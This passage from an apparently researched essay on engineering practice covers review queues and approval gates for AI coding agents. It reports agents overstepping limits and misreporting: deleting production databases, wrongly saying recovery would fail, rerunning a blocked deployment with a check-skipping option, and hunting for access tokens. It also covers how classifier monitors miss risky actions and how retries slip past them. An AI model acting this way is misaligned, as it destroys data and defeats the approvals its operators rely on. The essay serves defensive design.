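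Some mistakes will get past all of these rules, so a person should read a random sample of the low tier. Suppose the refund team merges 300 low-tier changes a month and an engineer spends ten minutes on each of 15, or two and a half hours in total. By the selection rule, each review saves only about 22 seconds on average, but the sample also tests the estimates used to justify merging the other 285 unread. If 5% of low-tier changes were wrong and each wrong one wasted 20 hours, a review would save an average of 36 minutes, more than the ten it takes, and the whole tier would need human readers.

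The harness should choose the sample at random, so neither agents nor engineers can predict which changes a person will read. When the engineer finds a change in the wrong tier, the team should correct the rule that put it there and check the other changes it let through. The first month's sample of fifteen may well contain no misplaced changes, but if 5% of changes were in the wrong tier, the engineer would probably find at least one within three months.

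## Matching the agents' output to review capacity

Sorting changes by risk reduces the number a person must read, but the same few reviewers still have to read those that remain. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. When pull requests arrive faster than people can review them, they wait longer or get less attention unless the harness slows the agents down.

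### How a review queue grows

Little's law connects the length of a queue with the time spent in it. Over a long period, the average number of items in a system equals the arrival rate times the average time each item spends there:

*L* = *λ* × *W*.

If 16 PRs arrive each day and each takes a quarter of a day to get a decision, four are open on average. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds for almost any queue that isn't steadily growing. A team with 60 open PRs and 12 decisions a day can conclude that a PR takes about five days to get a decision.

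Predicting the time from the workload requires a model. The simplest one assumes that PRs arrive at random and independently, at a constant average rate. Reviewers handle them one at a time in order of arrival, review times vary randomly around an average (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and every PR stays until it gets a decision. A new PR then finds *L* others in the system on average. If reviewers can complete *μ* reviews a day, each takes 1/*μ* days on average, so the new PR spends *W* = (*L* + 1)/*μ* days in the system. Replacing *L* with *λW* gives

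*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*).

For a team that can complete 20 reviews a day, the model gives these results (the numbers are illustrative):

| PRs arriving per day | Average number in the system | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | A tenth of a day |
| 16 | 4 | A quarter of a day |
| 18 | 9 | Half a day |
| 19 | 19 | A full day |
| 24 | Grows by 4 a day | Keeps growing |

Going from 16 to 19 arrivals increases the workload by less than a fifth but quadruples the wait. Reviewers who are nearly always busy have little spare time to catch up after a burst of PRs.

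If 24 PRs arrive a day, the backlog reaches 80 after 20 working days, and a new PR waits four days for review. Reviewers could keep up by spending 20 minutes on each PR instead of 24, and nobody would notice such a small cut. But if output keeps rising, they will end up skimming PRs or approving them unread, and the reviews will lose the benefit of their judgement.

Real queues are often worse than the model predicts because agents tend to finish several tasks at once and rejected PRs come back. Suppose 16 new PRs arrive each day and reviewers send back 10% of everything they read. They then have 16/0.9 ≈ 17.8 reviews to do a day, and each takes 0.45 days, including the wait. If they send back 20%, they have 16/0.8 = 20 reviews a day, which uses all their capacity, so the queue never settles. Worse code can therefore overload reviewers even if the number of new PRs stays the same.

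### What happened as agents wrote more code

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, studies these effects. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the version of 14 November 2026 follows 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026 and draws on 445 million recorded work events. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering departments, and include GitHub activity, Jira tasks, calendar events and records of which AI coding tools each firm adopted. Woodruff had just argued that agents produce code faster than developers can read it. He thinks the new version supports this claim, though it contradicts another of his.

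The figures in the press come from an earlier version with data up to March 2026, so the November estimates may differ. As Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) describes it, Chen and Stratton compared each firm before and after it adopted AI tools. They distinguished assistants, which complete code that people mostly write, from agents, which write and submit code themselves. After firms adopted agents, the earlier version found these changes:

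| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| PRs | +23% |
| Average time from opening a PR to merging it | +49% |
| Comments per PR | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Rate of completing feature tasks | No statistically significant change |

The average time rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, although one of its summary points wrongly gives 49% as the increase in comments. By Little's law, 23% more PRs taking 49% longer on average means about 83% more open PRs at any moment. The share of PRs that human reviewers sent back for corrections also nearly doubled, so rework probably caused part of the delay.

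Agents may still have added something despite the result for completed features, since a real increase could be too small to detect, or each task could have become larger. A preliminary version of the paper, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, had the same result. Jellyfish's account of that version suggests other explanations, such as firms using AI mainly on low-risk maintenance or spending the time saved on more testing. Jellyfish also reported that PRs were moving faster in its own data, whereas the later version found that they slowed down after firms adopted agents.

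Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap among GitHub developers. For agents that edit code alongside a developer, IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in PRs and 20% in releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the work would need both in fixed proportions.

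A simple calculation shows how restrictive 0.25 is. In the standard formula with this elasticity, if AI effort *A* and human effort *H* start at 1 and have equal weight (an illustrative assumption), output is

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Even with unlimited AI effort, output would rise by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

### A company that doubled its PRs

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies code review at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged PRs per engineer within twelve months. The study covers 196,212 PRs by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, it compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

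The company reached its target in the tenth month. The researchers' preferred model attributed an increase of about 46% per developer to AI use, though other methods gave smaller or larger estimates. Total PRs rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level then, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The share of PRs with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three PRs a month, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. This pattern is what the queue model would predict if capacity for careful review stayed fixed and reviewers approved the extra PRs without careful review, although some silent approvals may follow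 careful reading.

He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but a footnote shows that it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of PRs that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. The number of reverts (PRs that undo an earlier change) per developer rose more slowly than the number of PRs, so reverts fell slightly as a share of all PRs. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written PRs merged, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

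These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't rule out harm from less human review. As He and colleagues acknowledge, reverts and quick fixes miss many defects and outages, as well as code that has become harder to maintain. A service that refunds one customer in a thousand twice might run for months before anyone reverts the change responsible. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output. Rewarding engineers only for merged PRs encourages them to evade every control on the queue.

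Faros AI reports a much larger slowdown. It compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption, using the same data from 22,000 developers that showed an increase in unreviewed merges. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, the median time in review increased by 441.5%. Faros sells tools for measuring developers' work, and other things may have changed between the two periods, so the increase is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect.

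Open-source projects do not show the same delay. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent PRs had a lower median time to merge than human PRs in every month they studied. Many of those agent PRs had no reviewer other than the developer who started the agent, so a fast merge does not necessarily mean that an independent reviewer had time to spare.

### Whether review is the bottleneck

Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, argues that most teams have misidentified the problem. If the number of changes that have passed code review but are not yet deployed and switched on for users is well above zero, Octopus says, the constraint lies after review. It might be a manual test, a committee that must approve every release, or the lack of an easy way to deploy. Writing or reviewing code faster would then only increase the number of changes waiting to be released. Octopus says 8% of teams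 deploy each change independently, but does not explain where the figure comes from.

Some other data also suggest problems outside review. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites CircleCI's analysis of 28 million automated build and test runs. The number of runs rose by 59%, but activity on the main branch (the shared version of the code) fell by 7% for the median team. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, a five-year low. CircleCI sells build and test services, so it also has an interest in where teams look for the problem.

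GitLab's survey supports both sides. According to IT Brew, 85% of the 1,528 professionals surveyed thought AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. But the same report says AI's speed stops helping at compliance, security scanning, deployment and incident response. GitLab sells software for all of these stages. Octopus objects that such surveys don't count the changes waiting for release.

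The same objection weakens one inference from Chen and Stratton's work. The rate of completed features would stay flat whether changes were stuck before or after approval, so a flat rate doesn't show on its own that review is the bottleneck. Their evidence for a review bottleneck is the longer time to merge and the larger share of PRs sent back.

Octopus asks a good question, but a backlog of approved changes doesn't prove its case. Suppose a team approves 12 changes a day and releases all of them every second Friday. On average, about 60 approved changes are waiting for release, and each waits about five working days. If review takes one day, releasing more often would shorten customers' wait much more than faster review would. But each release contains only the 120 changes that reviewers approved, so faster review would put more changes into each release if the release process could handle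 them.

A team therefore has to look at what remains after a release and whether it grows from one release to the next:

| PRs waiting for review | Approved changes left after each release | What limits the number of changes reaching users |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | None | Review |
| Steady | Growing | Testing, approval or deployment after review |
| Growing | Growing | The stage after review, so start there |
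| Steady | None | Coding, or the supply of requests |

To count these, the harness should record when each change is ready for review, approved, merged, released and switched on for users. The time a PR opens is a poor substitute for the time it is ready for review. *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes in its account of a fintech startup that an open PR may not be ready for review, so an interval measured from its opening can include time spent writing the code.

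A team can settle whether review is its constraint by adding review capacity for a few weeks and counting the changes that reach users. If the number rises, review was the constraint. If only the pile of approved changes grows, Octopus is right about that team. Where review is not the constraint, limiting agents to the reviewers' pace will not be enough, and the limit should also cover changes waiting for release.

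### Keeping unready work out of the queue

The control that takes the least effort is requiring a minimum of evidence before a PR can enter the queue. The harness can require that the automated checks have passed on the current version, the PR contains the owner's request, and each important claim comes with a test the reviewer can repeat. Suppose six of the 24 daily reviews in the earlier example end with the reviewer asking for missing evidence. Requiring that evidence up front removes those six reviews, leaving the team with 18 a day, and the time to a decision settles at half a day.

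This uses computing time and delays some sound work. A one-line fix during an outage may not have a full set of tests, so the team needs an emergency route with a review afterwards. People can misuse that route when the queue is long, so the team should count how often people use it. Agents can also fill in required fields with plausible text, so the harness should supply the request and the test results itself.

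Some open-source projects restrict PRs based on who submits them. Ronacher describes how the Pi project automatically closes PRs from people the maintainers do not yet trust, and sometimes temporarily stops accepting outside contributions. Other projects limit how many PRs an outsider can have open, or turn off PRs completely. These rules are easy to enforce but turn away good newcomers. A company can't filter PRs by trust in the contributor when the same engineers start all the agents.

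### Capping unfinished work and pausing agents

A work-in-progress limit is the most direct control on the wait. If 24 PRs a day would arrive at a gate with a capacity of 20, the queue has no stable length. Now suppose the harness stops the arrivals whenever the number of PRs in the system reaches a limit. Under the other assumptions of the simple model, the results are:

| Limit on PRs in the system | Reviews completed per day | Average time to a decision |
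|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.0 | 0.17 days |
| 10 | 19.4 | 0.35 days |
| 20 | 19.9 | 0.78 days |
| None | 20 | Keeps growing |

A limit of 10 keeps the reviewers busy about 97% of the time. Raising the limit to 20 adds only half a review a day and more than doubles the wait. A limit of five is too strict for this team, unless shorter waits are worth losing two reviews a day.

Each team or agent fleet should have its own limit, or one engineer with 50 agents could fill the queue for everyone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and found that about 80% of PRs without signs of AI use received a review. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for PRs with such signs, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people who operated fleets of agents, the rate fell below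 30%. These figures can't show why fleet operators' PRs went unreviewed, but they suggest that the number of PRs one person submits matters more than whether AI wrote them.

The main drawback of a limit is that agents may sit idle. Urgent work may also have to wait because an abandoned PR occupies a place, so the harness should return PRs that nobody has worked on for several days. Engineers can evade the limit by putting several changes into one PR or by leaving finished work in drafts until a place opens. The team should therefore give large PRs more weight and count a task toward the limit as soon as an agent starts it.

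When the queue is full, the harness should stop handing out new tasks. It can use two thresholds, much as Node.js pauses a source at one level and restarts it when the buffer has drained. For example, it might stop assigning tasks at 10 queued PRs and resume at five, so that agents don't stop and start after every review. While they wait for new tasks, agents can repair rejected PRs or look for weak tests, though any resulting changes must also wait for a place in the queue.

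The shared code may also change while an agent is paused in the middle of a task, so it is usually better to let the agent finish the task and then pause it. Engineers under pressure may start agents on their own computers, outside the harness, so the repository should enforce the limit by refusing new PRs from any fleet that has reached it, wherever its agents run.

### Smaller batches and a merge queue

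Smaller PRs shorten the wait mainly by making review times more even. One 2,000-line PR can hold up a dozen small ones behind it. In the simple model, a PR takes a full day to get through review when 19 arrive each day. If every review took the same time, it would get through in just over half a day, with the same total reading.

The evidence from agent PRs is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that Claude Code's PRs were about eight times the median size of those in the other groups and waited longer for their first review, but it also notes that developers may have given the agents different kinds of tasks. At He and colleagues' company, the median PR grew from 35 to 61 lines as AI use rose, so PRs are unlikely to get smaller unless a rule requires it.

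Splitting work also adds review time. If a reviewer needs five minutes to understand the background of any PR, turning one PR into four adds 15 minutes. Agents can satisfy a line limit by splitting a single decision across several PRs, so the harness should prompt them to split work by decision and exempt mechanical changes from the limit.

A merge queue takes approved PRs in order, tests each one together with the main branch and the changes ahead of it, and merges it only if the combination passes. This prevents PRs that work on their own from breaking the service when combined. The queue doesn't reduce how much code people must read, but it saves engineers from investigating a broken main branch and repeatedly updating PRs that are ready to merge.

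The merge queue can become the bottleneck. If the tests take 20 minutes and run on one change at a time, the queue can merge at most 24 changes in an eight-hour day. Testing four changes together raises the maximum to 96, but if each has an independent 90% chance of passing, the batch passes only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). After a failure, the queue has to find the faulty change. Engineers may get around the queue by making emergency merges or rerunning a flaky test until it passes, so the harness should record both. If a conflict forces an agent to change approved code, the new version needs another review.

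### Removing the causes of repeated comments

Reviewers use up capacity each time they repeat a comment. Suppose, for illustration, that they ask agents four times a day to use the existing function for formatting money, and each request adds ten minutes of rereading. That takes 40 minutes a day, so a lint rule that takes four hours to write would save that much time in six working days. The increase in comments per PR that Chen and Stratton report suggests that firms with many agents may have a lot of this work to remove, although their figures don't show how many comments were repeats.

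The team can review the week's comments and look for the cause of any that recur. Adding a missing instruction may be enough for a preference, but a rule that affects payments needs a type, a test or a lint rule. The fintech startup had accumulated 45 standing corrections to its agents, and *Who Approved This?* classifies them by how each is enforced. Any team could use a similar list, because an agent can overlook a written instruction even after receiving the same correction many times.

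Every new rule needs maintenance, and a bad one rejects sound code. Agents can also follow a rule without fixing the problem behind it, for example by calling the approved formatting function and then editing its output. Before adding a rule, the team should run it on a few dozen accepted PRs to see what it would have rejected. After adding it, the team should check whether reviewers still make the comment the rule was meant to replace, and remove the rule if it creates more work than it saves.

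## Making a gate binding when an action cannot be undone

A faulty PR does no harm while it waits for review, and the team can usually revert it after the merge. But an agent with a terminal can delete data, spend money, publish a package or deploy a new version, and some of these actions are irreversible. A person has to approve the irreversible ones beforehand, and the agent must be unable to take them without that approval.

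### Approving a change and approving an action

The decision to run a script that deletes old ledger records depends on which database it will connect to, whether the latest backup finished, and whether an auditor has just asked for those records. Reviewers can't see any of this in the diff, and it can change an hour after the review, so approving the script doesn't settle whether to run it.

A request to act should therefore name the target, the exact command and the expected effect. For the deletion, the harness can first do a dry run that counts the records without removing them. The owner then approves "delete 41,200 records from the live ledger" (an illustrative number), and the harness stops if the count has changed when the script runs.

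Many dangerous actions never appear in a PR. An agent that runs into a storage error can delete the storage volume with one command, and a rule that every PR needs approval will not stop it.

Each request should cover one meaningful decision. Jarmak suggests that a single approval can authorise a fixed sequence of steps on one service and one version, but that deletions, new credentials and changes to access rules each need their own approval.

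### Proceed, notify or wait

An agent can have permission to proceed, to proceed and notify a person, or only to act after approval. The refund team might sort its agents' actions like this:

| Action | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code in the agent's own branch | Proceed | Version control keeps the old code |
| Refund an order on the test site | Proceed | No real money moves |
| Restart the refund service | Proceed and notify | The interruption is short, but repeated restarts point to a fault |
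| Switch refunds off | Proceed and notify | Customers wait longer, but the company loses no money |
| Switch refunds on, or deploy a new version | Wait | The service could pay people wrongly before anyone notices |
| Pay 300 customers a missing cent | Wait | The company can't take the money back |
| Publish the refund code as a public package | Wait | Strangers may copy it within minutes |
| Delete old ledger records | Wait | Nobody can restore them |

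The arrangement depends on the action, not on the review tier of the code that performs it. For example, switching refunds on may take one line of code that an engineer approved weeks ago.

A notice protects the company only if somebody reads it while the action is still reversible. If the storage provider keeps deleted files for 48 hours, an engineer who reads notices every working morning can reverse a deletion made on Tuesday. But if an agent deletes the files at six on Friday evening, the engineer won't read the notice until nine on Monday, 63 hours later, which is too late to recover them. The agent should therefore need approval to delete files just before a weekend.

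### Advisory and binding gates

A gate is binding only if a rejection stops the action; otherwise it is advisory. Jarmak built a queue for decisions that only a person was supposed to make, then found in an audit that some scripts skipped it whenever a required component was missing. The system could report that human approval existed while letting actions bypass it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another example from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. A deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check.

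Written rules are advisory too. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested coding agents with and without a one-page rules file, behind a gate that used a simple filter to block and log forbidden requests to a simulated service. Agents attempted something forbidden in five of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. In 45 other runs, with no gate and a neutral file, requests of the same kind reached the service in seven, though the service refused three of them.

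The filter's success is unsurprising because it only had to recognise a forbidden address. The experiment can't show how well the rules file works alone at these boundaries, because a scripting error left the gate on in every run there that used the file. The file may still have helped. In all five runs without the file, one agent used an access token it found in the repository. With the file, it tried this once, and the gate blocked it. Written rules are worth having if they reduce bad attempts, but something else must stop the rest.

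In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) likewise have the software around the agents enforce limits, rather than relying on agents to restrain themselves. Execution pauses at a checkpoint until a person gives permission.

### What makes a gate binding

The agent must be unable to perform the action until a person approves it. In one of Jarmak's examples, an agent that diagnoses a failed release can read the logs and compare versions but can't change anything. If a person approves its proposal to restore an earlier version, the agent receives a credential that works only for that operation and expires after the call. For code, the repository can similarly block a merge until it has a valid approval. The agent must also have no way to get the credential before approval. Anthropic's log includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other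 access tokens.

An approval should specify the exact version of the code, the target and the amount, and lapse if any of these changes. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a $3 refund correction and then use it for one of $3,000. The approval should also expire after a few hours, because circumstances may change even if the code doesn't.

The agent that requests an action must not be able to approve it. This is hard to ensure when the agent runs on an engineer's computer under the engineer's login, because it can click any approval button the engineer can. The approval could require a physical security key, or come from a second person whose account the agent can't use.

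Other agents whose work depends on the decision should pause before they merge or run anything that assumes approval. They can keep working in their own branches if the team is willing to throw that work away.

If nobody answers an approval request, the request must expire and the action must not happen. The harness can remind the owner or forward the request to a named deputy, but it should never treat a missed deadline as consent. The harness must also block the action when the approval system breaks down, which is where Jarmak's queue failed.

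An emergency may still justify bypassing the gate, for example to repair a database while customers are losing money. Jarmak recommends recording who is responsible for the exception, its reason and scope, the evidence available at the time and the follow-up required. The refund team could give the engineer on call a credential that lasts one hour and alerts a colleague when used. Someone else would review the action the next working day, and the engineer would lose emergency access if that review did not happen.

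### One approval from request to action

Suppose the ledger agent wants to convert the live ledger to a new format. The function agent needs that format, while the screen agent is working on the page layout.

| Time | Event | Request | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The ledger agent submits version 1 | Waiting | The function agent pauses and the screen agent continues |
| 11:30 | The owner rejects it because finance's Friday spreadsheet reads a column that the conversion deletes | Rejected | The harness stops the screen agent |
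| 13:00 | The agents submit version 2, which keeps the column | Waiting | Both remain paused |
| 13:20 | The owner approves version 2 for two hours | Approved | Both remain paused |
| 13:40 | Another team merges a change to the ledger code | Lapsed | Both remain paused |
| 14:10 | The owner reads what changed and approves version 3 | Approved | Both remain paused |
| 14:15 | The harness issues a credential for one run, and the ledger agent converts the ledger | Done | Both resume with the new plan |

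The rejection at 11:30 has to reach the screen agent as well as the agent that asked for approval. By then the screen agent had read the draft format and started to display data in it, although its task did not originally depend on the ledger. The harness can detect this new dependency if it records which files each agent reads. It keeps the screen agent's branch, because much of the layout is reusable, but blocks the merge until the work passes its tests under the new plan. If an agent is halfway through changing a shared test database, it should complete or reverse that step before it stops.

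The harness must check the approval immediately before the conversion begins. If it had checked only when the ledger agent picked up the task at 13:20, the conversion could have run on code the owner had never seen. A rejection after the conversion starts is too late, so the request should include the deadline for stopping it.

### Why a prompt for every action fails

A team could ask a person about every action instead of sorting them. Claude Code used to do roughly this by default, asking before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

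A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests that people engage more when asked about a whole piece of work than about a single command. Almost half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

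Anthropic tested the prompts more directly with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding exercise. At one point in each session, the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. People who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who didn't. We therefore can't infer much from the experiment about a careful engineer who gets one request a day, but it is strong evidence against relying on a stream of prompts.

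### Claude Code's auto mode and its errors

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which an AI classifier takes over most approvals. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no check. For other actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons at length only about the actions it flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

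Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943. Adding a person who clicks through prompts does very little to strengthen an automated check.

Auto mode did worse on real work. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 52 cases also include only actions that somebody had noticed.

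In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user said "Clean up the PR", which the classifier treated as permission to overwrite the branch's history. An approval tied to one exact action could not be interpreted that broadly.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test with much worse results. Auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs, and blocked 19.8% of safe ones. Even among the risky actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3%. This is a secondary account, and an AI model did much of the labelling. Still, the range from 11% to 81% shows how much the miss rate depends on whether the danger is obvious.

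Anthropic sells the product, but its own conclusion is cautious. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the refund team's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are bad. (The numbers are illustrative.) A monitor catches 80% of bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. It then produces

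10 × 0.80 + 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 8 + 100 = 108 alerts,

of which only 8 are real. An engineer who spends three minutes on each alert needs more than five hours a day, and dismisses about 12 false alarms for every real one. Two bad actions cause no alert at all.

Catching every bad action would add only two real alerts and leave the 100 false ones. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 18 alerts, 8 of them real. The team can also monitor only the actions that could do lasting harm. If there are 500 of these among the 10,000, and they include all 10 bad ones, the original monitor would raise about 13 alerts, 8 of them real.

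How much a false alarm disrupts work also depends on who receives it. Auto mode returns a refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way, so most false alarms lead to one retry and require no human attention. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it escalates to a person.

Retries give a bad action more chances to get through. If an agent tried three variants of the same dangerous action and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Real agents often switch to a safer approach after a refusal, so 43% is close to a worst case. For actions such as deleting the ledger, the harness should still ask a person after one refusal.

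### Three production failures

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs software. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it manually.

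Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve recovery, and add a planning-only mode for the agent. He also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The missing control was the separation of the databases, since the freeze was only an instruction and the agent still had write access to the live data.

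According to a Reuters story in The Standard about a Financial Times report, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes in December 2025, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

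Both accounts can be true, and they point to the same missing control. According to Hart's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes, but here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Those permissions let the agent act without the required approval.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake. In a later statement about outages on its retail site, Amazon said that one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A gate should therefore apply to the action, whether a person or an AI agent takes it.

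The third case has the clearest technical record. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the date as 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, said that one request to the hosting company Railway removed the database and all its volume-level backups. The outage lasted 30 hours.

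The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. In a passage reproduced by The Daily WTF, the founder says the company created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete storage.

On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab writes that deletions made on its website could be reversed for 48 hours, while the same deletions made through its API were immediate. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion. Railway had already documented the gap. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer had asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee quoted the documentation's warning that such deletions are permanent.

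PocketOS lacked a token limited to domains, a delay before deletion, and backups stored out of the token's reach. Any one of these would have prevented the permanent deletion or made recovery much easier. A human gate would have worked only if the token could not delete anything without human approval.

### Making actions reversible

Each of these failures would have mattered less if the action had been easy to reverse. Making actions reversible also reduces the number of approvals, because an action the team can undo may only need a notice.

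Jarmak's rule for backups is that no credential available to the agent should let it delete, rewrite or replace them, or shorten how long the company keeps them. The agent can still see when the last backup finished and whether a test restore succeeded. The rule also covers indirect routes, since an agent that can edit access rules could give itself the right to delete backups. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that Railway restored PocketOS's data from off-site disaster backups, which the deletion had not affected.

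A delay can make some other actions reversible. The refund service could hold each payment for two hours before sending it to the provider. Customers would hardly notice, and the team could cancel any wrong payment it found in that time.

In a staged release, a new version first handles a small share of the work and gets more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service makes 200 refunds a day and the new version handles 5% of them, or 10. If a fault makes the new version pay one in five refunds twice, it causes about two double payments a day instead of the 40 that a full release would cause. The fault has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁴) of appearing at least once in 14 refunds, so the team will probably see it within a day and a half.

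Rare faults are harder to find this way. If one refund in 200 is paid twice, the team needs about 600 refunds for a 95% chance of seeing a double payment, which takes two months at 10 refunds a day. It is better to provoke the fault in tests, for example by forcing timeouts, than to extend the first stage that long.

Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a measurement crosses a limit. For the refund service, a single order with more money refunded than paid should trigger it. A general error rate varies from hour to hour, so its limit must be high enough to avoid constant false alarms. People need to be notified of a rollback but don't need to approve it, because they have already approved the old version. Changing the limit, like changing the review tiers, should require a person's approval.

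Rollback restores the code but not the data. If the new version has written ledger entries in a format the old one can't read, rolling back may cause a second failure. The team can avoid this by adding the new column while the service keeps filling the old one. Weeks later, when nobody expects to roll back, an agent can ask to delete the old column. This limits the irreversible part to one small action with its own approval.

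Some actions can't be made reversible. A team can first publish a package to a private registry for a few colleagues to try, but once the package is public, withdrawing it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. An email to a thousand customers can't be undone either. Public releases and emails like this should always wait for a person's approval.

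## Testing whether a gate catches bad decisions

A gate can block every unapproved action and still let bad work through, because the reviewer may approve it. The approval rate doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose two engineers each approve 95 of 100 refund changes. One received five wrong changes and rejected all five. The other received 20 wrong changes and rejected five, so 15 got through. The 80% approval rate in the MarkovSim runs likewise doesn't show how much bad work was approved.

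### What a gate should record

To tell these engineers apart, the team has to learn which approved changes were wrong. The harness should therefore keep a record of each decision and connect it to what happened later, for example (the details are illustrative):

```
Version seen:     7c41e, with the model and harness that produced it
Evidence opened:  owner's request, diff, test order 1187
Not opened:       results of the timeout tests
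Time taken:       22 minutes of activity
Verdict:          approved after the reviewer corrected the rounding
Later outcome:    reverted after 9 days, because some customers were paid twice
```

The version reviewed shows whether the fault was already there when the reviewer looked. The evidence and the time can show that nobody examined the relevant test, although opening a page doesn't prove that someone read it.

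An approval rate doesn't show what reviewers corrected before approving. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query an agent writes, but only after fixing the query's filter or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat the error if it worked alone. Jarmak also wants the record to include requests that people rejected or left unanswered, since a list of completed actions leaves out the failures. If rollbacks rise along with approvals, the agents have probably not improved.

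Outcomes can take months to appear, and some faults are never found. A team that wants to know sooner whether a gate catches bad decisions has to test it.

### Planting faults

Planted faults test a review gate in the same way that mutation testing tests a test suite. Airports test security officers similarly with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. At many airports, EU rules require officers whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one airport.

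Suppose the refund team plants 20 faults in a quarter and its reviewers catch 12, or 60%. (The numbers are illustrative.) With so few faults, luck has a large effect on the result. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true catch rate:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

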